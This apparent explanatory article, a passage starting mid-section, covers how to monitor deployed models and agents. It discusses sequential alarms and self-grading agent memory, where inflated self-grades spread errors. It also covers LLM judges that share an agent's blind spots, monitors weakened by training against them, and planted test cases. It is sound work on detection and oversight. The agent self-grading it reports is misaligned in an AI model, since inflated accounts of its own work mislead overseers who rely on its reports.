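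For a fixed number of checks, engineers can divide the permitted rate by that number, which is called a *Bonferroni correction*. With 30 checks, each would use a rate of 0.17%, and the margin in the audit example would grow from 4.5 points to about 7.2. The wider margin makes real decline harder to detect, and the correction no longer holds if the team keeps checking after day 30.

A *sequential test* controls the chance of a false alarm over the whole period, however often engineers look and whenever they stop. One way to construct such a test is to imagine a gambler who bets against the claim that the error rate is at most 5%. The gambler starts with $1. Each time an audited prediction is wrong, the money is multiplied by 1.95, and each time one is right, by 0.95. If the error rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is

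0.05 · 1.95 + 0.95 · 0.95 = 1

The bet is therefore fair, and at lower error rates the gambler loses on average. In either case, a theorem of probability limits the chance of the money ever reaching $20 to at most 5%. Engineers can therefore check after every case and raise an alarm at $20, keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm within that limit. If the true error rate is 12%, the money takes an average of about 90 cases to reach $20.

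Prediction-powered risk monitoring uses a different sequential method, based on confidence bounds. It raises an alarm when

lower bound on average error since launch > upper bound on error at launch + tolerance

The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, with a chosen probability. The method corrects its estimates with true labels, so poor estimates delay the alarm but do not weaken the guarantee.

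In one experiment, an image classifier received increasingly noisy pictures, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled pictures at each step. The average error passed the limit at step 600. Prediction-powered monitoring, using estimates from a stronger model, raised an alarm at about step 760. A monitor that used only the labels raised one at about step 800, and a monitor without labels raised none during the experiment. When the estimates came from the classifier's own confidence instead, the alarm came at about step 760, compared with 790 for labels alone.

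In the second experiment, a small language model began to receive harder questions at step 200, and its average error passed the limit at step 280. The alarms came at about step 500 with prediction-powered monitoring and 530 with labels alone. With adaptive weights, better synthetic labels moved the average alarm from step 509, using a small Qwen model, to step 450, using GPT-4.1. The gains are useful but modest, and the experiments allowed a total false-alarm probability of up to 25%, which many teams would find too high.

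The delay arises partly because the rule averages error over the whole time since launch. If the error rate is 5% for 900 steps and then jumps to 25% for 100, the average is only 7%. The rule suits a team that wants to detect lasting harm and can tolerate a short rise in error. A hospital that needs to detect sudden failures would have to test recent error instead, and would need enough recent labels to make that test useful.

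## Agents that learn from their own records

When true outcomes are late or unavailable, an agent that learns during use often has to grade its own work. Its behaviour can then change, for better or worse, without retraining, because the software changes the text it adds to the model's input, including records of earlier tasks. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed.

### How a fixed model can change

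Suppose an agent answers a company's questions by writing database queries. It works in a cycle:

1. The agent receives a question and writes a query.
2. The agent, or a closely related model, judges whether the result looks right.
3. The software stores the question, the query and the grade.
4. When a similar question arrives, the software retrieves the record and adds it to the model's input.
5. The agent writes a new query with the old one as an example.

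Someone asks an agent how many customers the company has, and the agent's query also counts cancelled accounts. The number looks plausible, so the agent grades the query as correct and saves it. A month later, it copies the query for a similar question and stores a second wrong record. The next time, it finds two examples that agree. The same process would have spread a good method if the first query had been right.

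Errors can also build up within one long task, without any stored records. If each step succeeds independently with probability r, a task of H steps succeeds with probability r^H. At 95% per step, a 16-step task succeeds only 44% of the time. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) had nine models follow a hidden chain of links. Seven of them always succeeded with two steps, but none succeeded more than 33% of the time with 16. Most of these models were old or small, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the results are weak evidence about current agents. These errors also end with the task, whereas a stored error can affect every later task that retrieves it.

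### Agents imitate what they retrieve

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on networked devices. When a task retrieved from memory closely resembled the new one, the agent's new output usually resembled the old output. The researchers call this *experience-following*, and it helps the agent if the old output was correct but harms it otherwise.

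Each agent started with 100 or 180 records. The researchers then compared four rules for adding new ones:

| Rule | Hospital questions | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add what agrees with the true answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Adding every record hurt performance in the two tasks where the agent was usually wrong, because most of the new records were also wrong. On network attacks, where the agent was right 60% of the time, adding every record made almost no difference. The last rule represents careful human review, but Xiong and colleagues simulated the reviewer with the true answers, which a deployed agent would not have.

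They also tested whether errors in the records caused the damage. In the driving task, they kept the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's old paths with the true ones. Performance improved immediately, and the gap between the two versions widened over time if the agent stored everything or relied on a language model to approve records. This is evidence of *error propagation* from old records to new ones.

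Deleting bad records helps only if the results are judged accurately. Xiong and colleagues removed records that had repeatedly led to poor results. This raised accuracy on network attacks from 63% to 68% when they used the true answers to judge results, but lowered it from 61% to 53% when they used a language model.

### How inflated grades feed the loop

Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, worked out how far this loop can go when an agent grades itself. They describe a record's influence as

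influence = chance of retrieval · trust

An inflated grade can increase both how often a record is retrieved and how much it influences the agent. Some software prefers records with high grades, so it retrieves an overrated record more often. Other software ignores the grades and retrieves the most similar records, but the agent still sees the grades. If the agent gives three times as much weight to records marked correct, wrongly marking a record correct triples its influence. The grade is a proxy for correctness, so Goodhart's law applies to an agent that relies on it.

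Let p be the share of trusted records, those graded correct, that are actually wrong. The agent's error rate on new tasks is

e = e₀ + κ · p

where e₀ is the error rate with clean records and κ, the *coupling*, is how strongly wrong records raise it. The grader's *leniency* ℓ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and its *sensitivity* s is the share of right answers that it accepts. The wrong share among newly trusted records is then

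p_next = e · ℓ / (e · ℓ + (1 − e) · s)

The loop settles when p_next equals p. Asadolahi and colleagues measured these quantities on BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions about real databases, with an agent that retrieved the four most similar records for each question. They found e₀ = 0.32, κ = 0.38, ℓ = 0.76 and s = 0.90. If the memory starts clean and each round replaces the trusted records with new ones, the shares are:

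| Round | Agent's error rate | Wrong share of newly trusted records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 28% |
| 2 | 43% | 39% |
| 3 | 47% | 43% |
| 4 | 48% | 44% |
| Limit | 49% | 45% |

The grader's mistakes alone would leave 28% of trusted records wrong, and feedback would raise this to 45%. The researchers observed 42%. The loop does not make every trusted record wrong. With the other values unchanged, the coupling would have to rise to 0.68 for that to happen.

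The agreement between 45% and 42% is encouraging but not a strict test. The researchers measured the coupling against the share of all retrieved records that were wrong but trusted, while the formula applies it to the share of trusted records that were wrong. Using the first definition for both gives about 41%, which fits equally well.

The coupling itself is less certain because the evidence for it is a correlation. The agent erred on 32% of questions when its retrieved records were clean and on 61% when they were all wrong but trusted. This difference may arise only because similar questions are hard for the same reason. The correlation also appeared within each of the benchmark's three difficulty levels, but these levels are too coarse to rule that out.

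### Why a stronger judge may not help

A checker could lower the grades of wrong records if its verdicts correlate with whether the records are correct and its mistakes are largely independent of the agent's. Suppose an agent has graded 200 answers. It trusts 100, of which 40 are wrong, and has correctly rejected the other 100. Two checkers each review all 200, and in each case the software stops trusting any answer the checker rejects.

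| Checker | Accuracy on all 200 | Trusted answers left | Wrong among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Judge with the agent's blind spots | 85% | 90 | 30 (33%) |
| Independent check | 80% | 56 | 8 (14%) |

The judge is more accurate overall because it agrees with the agent on all the easy cases, but it accepts 30 of the 40 bad answers that the agent mistook for good ones. The independent check makes more mistakes, including rejecting 12 good answers, but it catches 32 of the 40 bad ones.

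Asadolahi and colleagues derive how much a checker can achieve. Write its error as β times the agent's grading error plus unrelated noise. For β between 0 and 1, moving the grades part of the way towards the checker's verdicts can remove at most this share of the variance in the agent's grading errors:

(1 − β)² / ((1 − β)² + v)

where v is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the agent's grading errors. With v = 1, the share is 50% if the errors are independent (β = 0), 20% if β = 0.5, and zero if β = 1. The researchers call independence a necessary condition, but by their own formula a partly independent checker still helps somewhat.

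They then tried several checkers on 300 factual answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written and graded. The correlation between the grades and the truth was 0.22 at first, and the last column shows how much each checker improved it.

| Checker | Correlation with truth | Correlation of its errors with the agent's | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | +0.03 |
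| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | +0.10 |
| Average of the three | 0.20 | 0.33 | +0.05 |
| Check against retrieved documents | 0.76 | 0.05 | +0.59 |

The larger judges were more accurate, but their errors also resembled the agent's more closely. Averaging could not remove mistakes that the judges shared, and when all three agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. This is probably because each judge, like the agent, relied on what it had learned in training, while the retrieved documents provided new evidence.

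These questions were unusually hard for the agent, which was right on only 15 of the 144 answers it trusted. Judges might do better on easier questions, and newer judges might do better on these. GPT-5.4 helped a little even on these questions, so a stronger judge can be useful, but its strength alone does not show that its errors are independent.

For the database agent, Asadolahi and colleagues built a check that needs neither a judge nor the true answers. It lowers a record's grade if the query fails to run, gives different results when repeated, or returns nothing where the question expects an answer. It also lowers the grade if the query searches for a name that is not in the question, since the agent may have copied that name from an old record. The check missed many wrong records, but 90% of the records it flagged were wrong, compared with about 46% of all records.

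The agent answered 52.4% of questions correctly without memory, 54.0% with self-graded memory and 56.9% with corrected grades. Self-graded memory helped even though about two in five trusted records were wrong. The correction raised accuracy by 1.9 points with one order of questions and 3.9 points with another. That gain comes partly from new information the check gave the agent about which queries had failed, as well as from undoing inflated grades.

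### Lessons that distort experience

Full records are long, so many agents condense them into *lessons*, short rules for later tasks. This can introduce errors even when every record is correct. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 grid puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. They gave the model the correct solutions and had it update its lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 53% of the same puzzles when it used the lessons. When it saw all 19 puzzles together at each update, it solved every one, even after 50 rounds.

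The trouble therefore came from rewriting the lessons piece by piece. As in model collapse, details disappear and early mistakes carry over from one version to the next. Newer models have the same problem. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues let agents inspect, revise and delete their own memories over 400 steps:

| Model | Accuracy without memory | Best accuracy with memory | Accuracy at step 400 |
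|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved at first and then declined, but only two ended up less accurate than they were without memory. Claude Sonnet 5 was still eight points more accurate than it was without memory.

A lesson written after a chance failure can also lead an agent to choose a less reliable tool. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, invented 256 tasks, each with two tools and a log of at least 180 past runs per tool that showed which was more reliable. After the better tool failed once by chance, a model wrote a lesson about the failure. A fresh session of the same model then read the log and the lesson and chose a tool for the next run. Across 11 current models, the fresh sessions chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared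 with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson.

The effect varied widely across models. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39% of these cases, while five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, showed little or no effect. The effect was also much smaller when the log stated that failures were independent of one another. Without that statement, a model might reasonably infer from a recent failure that the tool had broken. Changing the writing instruction to let the model say that nothing needed to change reduced the overall rate to 3.1%. The experiment tested only one step of the loop, in which a model read a single lesson once.

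### Errors that return after deletion

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an agent might relearn a wrong lesson after it has been deleted. Suppose the database agent wrongly concludes that the customer table lists only active accounts. It writes queries on that assumption, and the software stores them. An engineer deletes the lesson, but the agent later reads the stored queries and infers the same rule from them. Wang and colleagues call this *error reproduction*.

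Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps the records and outcomes but no lessons. For each new task, the agent either uses the old records directly or writes a temporary lesson from them, which the software discards after the task. They tested it on text versions of household tasks, online shopping and science experiments, with three models and ten rounds of learning.

| What the agent stores | Average success |
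|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Records and lessons | 49.3% |
| Records | 53.5% |
| Records, with temporary lessons (Anti-Persistence) | 59.9% |

Anti-Persistence did best in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. Both exceptions involved the model Gemma 4. On household tasks, an older method called Reflexion, which stores the model's comments on its failures, scored 98.0%, compared with 97.3% for Anti-Persistence. On science experiments, storing both records and lessons scored 56.3%, compared with 54.1%. Each gap was smaller than the variation between runs of Anti-Persistence. The paper's title overstates its results, since every design in the table did better on average than an agent without memory.

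The evidence that errors reproduce is weaker. Wang and colleagues marked a lesson as harmful if tasks that used it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that did not. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons derived from records made under a harmful lesson were more likely to be harmful too. Task difficulty could explain this pattern, because agents may fail at hard tasks whatever lesson they use. In a more direct comparison, storing the temporary lessons instead of discarding them lowered success in all four settings, by 3 to 28 points. But reusing bad lessons could cause this drop even if the agent never inferred them again.

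Discarding every lesson also loses the good ones. When GPT-5.5 screened new lessons before an agent stored them, success on the shopping benchmark rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) describes another approach, protecting lessons that the agent's own checks have repeatedly supported. This reduced forgetting of old tasks, but if the agent's checks are lenient, it might also protect lessons that are wrong.

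In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) instead link every lesson to the record behind it, so that the agent can check the lesson before using it. Across eight sets of tasks, the average score was 79.5% without memory, 87.0% with lessons alone and 90.2% with linked lessons. The memory did not change during the test, so these results show that links help an agent use its lessons, but not that they would stop a feedback loop.

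Their study also shows why a failure after a memory update is weak evidence against the memory. When rerun without memory, the agent failed 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved before. With linked lessons, it failed only 4.5%. A language model examined failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory. It traced 52% of these failures to a stored item that the agent had followed and found no link to memory in the rest.

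### Little evidence from live agents

Almost all of this evidence comes from benchmarks rather than live deployments. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) mentions a production agent that worked reliably for weeks and then got worse after its memory was condensed again, but this is a second-hand report of a single case. The fault in Claude Code also occurred in live use, but that agent was not learning from records of earlier tasks.

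*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports a 42% relative decline in task success, from 87.3% to 50.6%, in a simulation of 847 workflows modelled on the behaviour of GPT-4 and Claude 3 systems. The decline is the difference between workflows that scored high on a "stability index" and workflows that scored low. The index includes the rate of human intervention and the pattern of errors, so some link with failure is built in. The figure is a projection from the simulation's assumptions and does not show how much any real agent declined.

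Even on benchmarks, it is hard to say why an agent that learns from its own records gets worse. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), which mainly studied web-browsing agents built on one model, suggests that task quality, memory design and the underlying model all contribute, but it does not separate their effects. The loop could be weaker or stronger in live use. A programming agent can run tests, and users may correct its mistakes, both of which bring in outside evidence. But an agent that answers the same few questions every day will retrieve its old answers more often than one that faces a varied benchmark. Untested lessons also add to a team's agentic technical debt.

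## Designing monitoring for models and agents

Every measurement of decay has weaknesses, so a team has to decide which ones to combine and how to check them. It can plan its monitoring in six steps:

1. State the target and the harm to prevent.
2. Trace how the system's outputs can return as inputs.
3. Choose proxies that fail for different reasons.
4. Fix the size and timing of a random audit sample.
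5. Set alarms and decide in advance how to respond to each one.
6. Recheck every proxy against the target.

Two invented examples show how the steps work. One is a lender's model that predicts whether an applicant will repay a one-year loan. The other is an agent that answers an online shop's customers, looks up their orders and issues refunds.

### The target, the harm and the loops

The lender's target is a correct estimate of each applicant's chance of repaying, and it does harm if it lends to people who cannot repay or refuses people who would have repaid. The shop's target is for customers to get what they are entitled to, and the agent does harm if it refunds the wrong person, reveals somebody's address or leaves a customer without help.

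Writing this down first keeps a team from adopting whatever its software already counts as its measure. The shop's software might count a conversation as resolved if no employee had to step in, but that would include conversations where the customer gave up.

The team then follows each output to see whether it can come back:

| Output | How it can return |
|---|---|
| The lender rejects an applicant | The next model has no repayment record to learn from |
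| The lender charges a high interest rate | The borrower is more likely to default, which seems to confirm the prediction |
| The agent stores a wrong answer | The agent copies it in a later conversation |
| The agent grants a doubtful refund | Customers learn which stories work and repeat them |
| The agent gives poor help | The customer leaves and disappears from the data |

For each of these loops, the team needs some evidence unaffected by the loop. The lender could approve a few applicants at random, and the shop could ask experts to review conversations without seeing how the agent graded itself.

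### Sculley's three starting points

Sculley and colleagues recommend starting with prediction bias, action limits and upstream checks. *Prediction bias* is a difference between the distributions of predicted and observed labels. If the lender's model expects 100 defaults among 1,000 loans and 160 borrowers default, the lender should investigate the gap.

Comparing a model's average prediction with the average outcome is easy and can detect sudden changes in the world, but a model that always predicts the average also passes this check. Suppose 60 of 800 employees and 40 of 200 self-employed borrowers default. A model that gives everyone a 10% risk correctly predicts 100 defaults, but it doesn't distinguish safe applicants from risky ones. Checking each group separately reveals the problem, because the model predicts 80 defaults among employees and 20 among the self-employed, rather than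 60 and 40. But a model that used only the two group averages would pass even this check.

*Action limits* cap what a system may do. The shop could pause its agent's refunds after 50 in an hour until an employee has investigated. Sculley and colleagues advise setting such limits loosely enough that they do not trigger needlessly. A limit would stop an agent that suddenly refunds everyone, but not one that sends every tenth refund to the wrong person.

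*Upstream checks* cover the system's data sources. The lender would test whether credit records arrive complete and on time, and a warning about those records should also reach the people who run the model. If the model fails, they should warn every team that uses its scores.

### Proxies that fail for different reasons

The lender learns about prediction bias only when loans come due, so it also needs faster proxies. Solozobov lists seven kinds, each with a blind spot. Applied to the lender, they are:

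| Proxy | Blind spot |
|---|---|
| Distribution of the model's scores | Scores can stay stable while borrowers' behaviour changes |
| Drift in the features | The inputs can change without doing harm |
| The model's confidence | The model can be confident and wrong |
| Disagreement between models | All the models can get worse in the same way |
| Rates of rejection and manual review | Slow changes can stay within the normal range |
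| Early outcomes, such as missed first payments | Later outcomes are still unknown |
| Labels estimated by another model | The other model can drift too |

Scores, features and confidence are available immediately, but none of them changes if only the outcomes change. Missed first payments arrive later but provide new evidence, so monitoring them alongside any one of these three signals is more useful than monitoring two of the three.

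Suppose that each of two proxies misses 20% of decays. The share that both miss is

0.2² + r · 0.2 · 0.8

where r is the correlation between their misses. If the misses are independent, r is 0 and both proxies miss 4% of decays. If r is 0.5, both miss 12%, three times as many.

| Rule | Decays missed if r = 0 | Decays missed if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm if either proxy reacts | 4% | 12% |
| Alarm only if both react | 36% | 28% |

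Raising an alarm only when both proxies signal decay reduces false alarms but misses many more cases than raising one when either does. A team can estimate how often the proxies fail together from past failures or from faults it creates on purpose. If each proxy misses 20 of 100 such faults, and 12 of those are missed by both, the proxies probably share a weakness, because independent proxies would both miss only about 4. Training a system against its monitor can make the monitor unreliable, so at least one proxy should play no part in training.

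### Four levels of an agent's work

An agent's final result is not enough to judge its work. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, points out that tests usually examine only the final state, although a run can involve hundreds of steps. The shop would monitor its agent at four levels:

| Level | What to check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Did the agent follow the required order? | It discusses an order before confirming the customer's identity |
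| Tool calls | Did it use the right tool with the right details? | It enters the wrong order number |
| Final result | Does the shop's database show the correct outcome? | It promises a refund but never issues one |
| Later consequences | Did the solution last? | The customer has to write again a week later |

Ordinary code can do many of these checks. For example, a program can compare each promised refund with the payment records, which the agent did not write. A person or a language model has to judge whether an explanation was clear or a refusal was fair.

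Later consequences are the hardest to trace to their causes. Naveed and colleagues recommend giving each request an identifier that stays with it through every model call, tool call and later outcome. The shop could then trace a disputed refund back to the step that went wrong. It should also survey some customers at random, because a customer who never writes again may be satisfied or may have stopped shopping there.

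### How reliable are language-model judges?

A shop with thousands of conversations a day cannot have people read them all, so it might use a language model as a judge. With explicit criteria, such judges can agree closely with people. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, a judge and human annotators agreed on whether the agent had succeeded in 97% of 100 runs. *Cohen's kappa*, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.94:

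kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

These figures imply chance agreement of about 50%, so successes and failures must have been roughly balanced. A live agent may fail much less often. If it fails in 5% of conversations, a judge that approves everything agrees with people 95% of the time, but its kappa is zero.

Even a good judge's flags are often false when failures are rare. Suppose a judge misclassifies 3% of good conversations and 3% of failures. Among 10,000 conversations with 500 failures, it flags 485 failures and 285 good conversations, so 37% of its flags are false.

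Human labels are also an imperfect standard. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4% of success labels. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), a judge built on GPT-4o matched an expert auditor's labels for 522 support cases better than ordinary annotators did on almost every measure, and worked about 15 times faster. The judge answered three yes-or-no questions about a written summary, which is easier than assessing a whole conversation.

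Evaluators agree less often when the evidence is ambiguous. *SciIntBench* (2026) tested how models respond to requests that might violate research ethics. Two judges agreed on 96.3% of all responses, but on 92.4% of responses to covert requests. Human annotators also agreed least on the covert requests.

The study most relevant to the shop had much less encouraging results. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared human ratings of 242 retail and telecom conversations with ratings by GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The table shows average scores for telecom conversations in which the agent had no extra information about the user. The models' scores are calculated from the ratios in the paper.

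| Measure | People | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient use of turns | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| User experience | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Goal achieved despite speech-recognition errors | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Safety of irreversible actions | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The two judges gave similar scores even where both differed widely from the human annotators, so adding the second judge would not have revealed the problem. The gaps in safety and goal achievement were smaller in retail but still present. All three annotators scored goal achievement much lower than the judges did in these telecom conversations, although the annotators' scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.11. The study compares averages, not verdicts on individual conversations, so even a close match does not prove that people and judges identified the same failures. Newer judges might do better. Employees of the software company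 Sprinklr wrote the study.

A judge's errors distort an estimated failure rate less if they go in both directions. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a judge that saw a phone agent's full record of actions disagreed with people on 148 criteria. It was too lenient on 79 and too strict on 69, so its errors largely cancelled in the average. They would still matter to a shop that used the individual verdicts to decide which customers to call back.

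In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judge models repeated their own verdicts 86% of the time and agreed with each other 76% of the time. Asking a judge several times and taking the majority verdict reduces random variation but not bias, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found that judges can be highly consistent and still agree poorly with people.

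A judge good enough to monitor an agent's choice of tools may not be good enough to monitor safety, so the shop should validate its judge separately for each measure. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) did this for judges of agents' goals, plans and actions, and kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.86 across five measures on one set of tasks.

### How many cases to audit

Suppose the shop's agent normally makes a serious mistake in 5% of conversations, and the shop wants to know if this rises to 10%. The number of random labels it needs is roughly

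n = ((1.645 · √(0.05 · 0.95) + 0.84 · √(0.10 · 0.90)) / (0.10 − 0.05))² ≈ 150

The 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate of a one-sided test at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting the rise at 80%. The formula is an approximation, because the shop has to set its alarm at a whole number of mistakes. With 150 conversations, an alarm at 12 mistakes has an 83% chance of detecting the rise and a 7.4% chance of a false alarm. Moving the alarm to 13 lowers those chances to 75% and 3.9%.

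These figures apply to a single test. A shop that repeats the audit every week should use a sequential test to keep false alarms from accumulating. Smaller rises also take many more labels to detect, about 820 for a rise from 5% to 7%.

Annotators in the study by Singh and colleagues spent about 24 to 36 minutes labeling each case, so labeling 150 similar conversations would take 60 to 90 hours. The shop can avoid some of this work by having the judge score every conversation and using the audit to correct the judge's average.

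Random audits are a poor way to find rare but serious failures. If the agent reveals private data in one conversation in 1,000, a sample of 150 has only a 14% chance of including one such conversation. The shop should also check every conversation in which the agent opens a customer's account or issues a large refund, but keep these results separate from those of the random sample.

The lender can collect 150 outcomes from old loans, but these come from decisions made a year ago and cover only the applicants it accepted. It could audit recent decisions by asking experts to check applicants' documents, though that would reveal errors in the data rather than future defaults.

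### Alarms that people will answer

*Alarm fatigue* develops when people receive so many false or unimportant alarms that they stop paying attention. Suppose real decay occurs in 10 of 1,000 weeks. A monitor that detects 80% of these cases and raises false alarms in 5% of normal weeks will go off about 58 times, and only eight of those alarms (14%) will be real.

Naveed and colleagues conclude that adding monitors, or making them more sensitive, often increases manual investigation without improving responses. A single late data feed might set off separate alarms for missing values, drift and unusual scores. The team should combine these into one alarm and name someone to investigate it.

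The response can also depend on how strong the evidence is. Solozobov proposes a scale that starts with more manual reviews, moves to a more cautious lending policy and then a committee review, and ends with withdrawing the model. In tests on Lending Club loans, a combined severity score rose from 0.583 to 0.833 and then 1.000 as more monitors triggered. But natural drift also pushed the score to its maximum in later periods, because the comparison data stayed fixed. A lender that used this scale for several years without updating the comparison data would eventually stay at the highest alarm level.

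Some problems are too urgent to wait for a person, and Sculley and colleagues consider automatic responses to them well worth building. Naveed and colleagues more cautiously suggest that software should at first only recommend a response, then carry it out with human approval, and act alone only after it has proved reliable. The right choice depends on how much harm a mistake could do. The shop can safely let software pause refunds for an hour, but automatic retraining could make a faulty model worse.

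### When retraining is the wrong response

Retraining suits a model whose world has changed and whose new labels are trustworthy. Other causes call for something else:

| What the team finds | Better response |
|---|---|
| A data source has stopped updating | Repair the source and leave the affected records out of training |
| A new prompt or software version made the agent worse | Restore the previous version |
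| The model's predictions led to action that changed the outcomes | Correct the accuracy measure before changing the model |
| Rejected applicants have no outcomes | Collect some outcomes at random |
| The agent keeps retrieving a wrong answer | Remove the answer and anything the agent derived from it |
| Inputs have drifted, but an audit finds no harm | Keep the model and update the comparison data |

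Retraining in the last case can do harm, because a new model can fail on cases that the old one got right. The team therefore needs to diagnose the problem before it acts, and current monitoring is weakest at diagnosis. Naveed and colleagues found that locating the cause among connected components was the most frequently reported challenge, mentioned by 31 of their 94 sources. Few existing tools help with it, and the automatic responses in the literature are mostly retraining and blocking unacceptable outputs.

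### Gradual rollout and planted test cases

In a gradual rollout, a small, random share of cases gets a new version before the rest do. The shop might send 5% of its conversations to a new agent and compare the two agents' error rates. To distinguish a 10% error rate from a 5% one as reliably as before, it would need about 340 labelled conversations from each agent, because it now has to estimate both rates.

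The rollout must also last long enough for the harm to appear. If customers typically dispute refunds after three weeks, a two-day trial will miss those disputes. Some feedback loops may appear only at full scale, when the new version produces most of the data.

Companies can start even more cautiously by running a new model in *shadow mode*, where nobody uses its predictions. Solozobov describes such "ghost" models at the payment company Adyen. Companies can use them to see where two models disagree without putting customers at risk, but they can't use them to detect a feedback loop, because the predictions don't affect anyone.

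*Planted test cases* show whether the monitoring works. The shop could have an invented customer ask its agent for a refund on somebody else's order, then check whether the agent refuses and, if it doesn't, whether an alarm goes off. Naveed and colleagues recommend a broader version called *fault injection*, in which engineers deliberately corrupt data or break a tool and see whether the monitoring identifies the right component. They would use a separate copy of the system if the fault could harm real customers.

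If the monitors detect 40 of 50 planted faults, the detection rate is 80%, give or take 11 percentage points. It is probably lower for unexpected failures, because engineers can plant only faults they have thought of. A planted session with an hour's pause would have revealed the lost reasoning in Claude Code, but nobody thought to test one. Engineers also have to keep planted cases out of the training data and the agent's memory, or the tests will create a new feedback loop.

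### Rechecking the proxies

To find out whether a proxy still works, a team has to examine both flagged and unflagged cases. Suppose the shop's judge flags 770 of 10,000 conversations. Experts review 100 flagged conversations and find 63 real failures, then review 100 unflagged ones and find two.

These results suggest about 485 failures among the flagged conversations and 185 among the rest, so the judge misses about 28% of all failures. If the experts had reviewed only flagged conversations, they would have learned nothing about these misses. But an estimate based on two failures in 100 conversations is very uncertain, so the shop should review more of the unflagged conversations before relying on it.

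The shop should repeat this check on a schedule and whenever it changes the agent, the judge or the judge's instructions. When the judge changes, the shop can also run the new judge on old conversations that experts have labelled, to separate a change in the judge from a change in the agent. Each time a group of loans comes due, the lender can similarly test whether missed first payments still predict defaults as well as they did a year earlier.

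### Little testing in live production

Teams that buy monitoring software usually cannot rely on published evidence that it works. Of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed in November 2026, 78 present a monitoring approach or tool. Only nine of those evaluate monitoring in live production, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and 45 give no formal evaluation. Most of the 45 are product websites, so the figures do not show that the tools fail, but a buyer should test a tool with planted faults before depending on it.

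The gap is widest for generative AI, including agents. Of the 50 sources on this subject, 33 are tool websites. No source in the review covers monitoring of a whole system, from data preparation to the effects on the business.

### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act requires some monitoring of *high-risk* systems, which include most models that assess people's creditworthiness but not ordinary customer-service agents. Article 15 (as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn in use to eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. They must also take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain.

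This wording does not clearly cover a fixed model that changes the outcomes it predicts. It is also unclear whether an agent "continues to learn" if its stored records change but its weights do not.

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, following a written plan. Recital 155, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that this should include interactions with other AI systems where relevant. The European Union changed some of the dates in its Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect in July 2026:

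| Requirement | Date |
|---|---|
| Article 15, for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | December 2, 2027 |
| Article 15, for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Article 72 | August 2, 2026 |
| Official guidance and a template for monitoring plans | Due by September 2, 2027 |

The amendment did not postpone Article 72, which kept the Act's general starting date, so Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, lists the monitoring duty as in force for some Annex I products. Its practical effect is uncertain because the amendment did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Systems already in use when those rules begin to apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Solozobov notes that the Act does not specify how to monitor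 a system whose labels have not yet arrived.

*Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the difficulties of monitoring rather than setting rules. It draws on a literature review and practitioner workshops, where participants repeatedly asked for guidance on methods. According to RadarFirst's *Why AI Incident Management Must Evolve*, the study divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. A summary by the consultancy iason lists feedback loops between people and AI among the problems that remain hard to understand.
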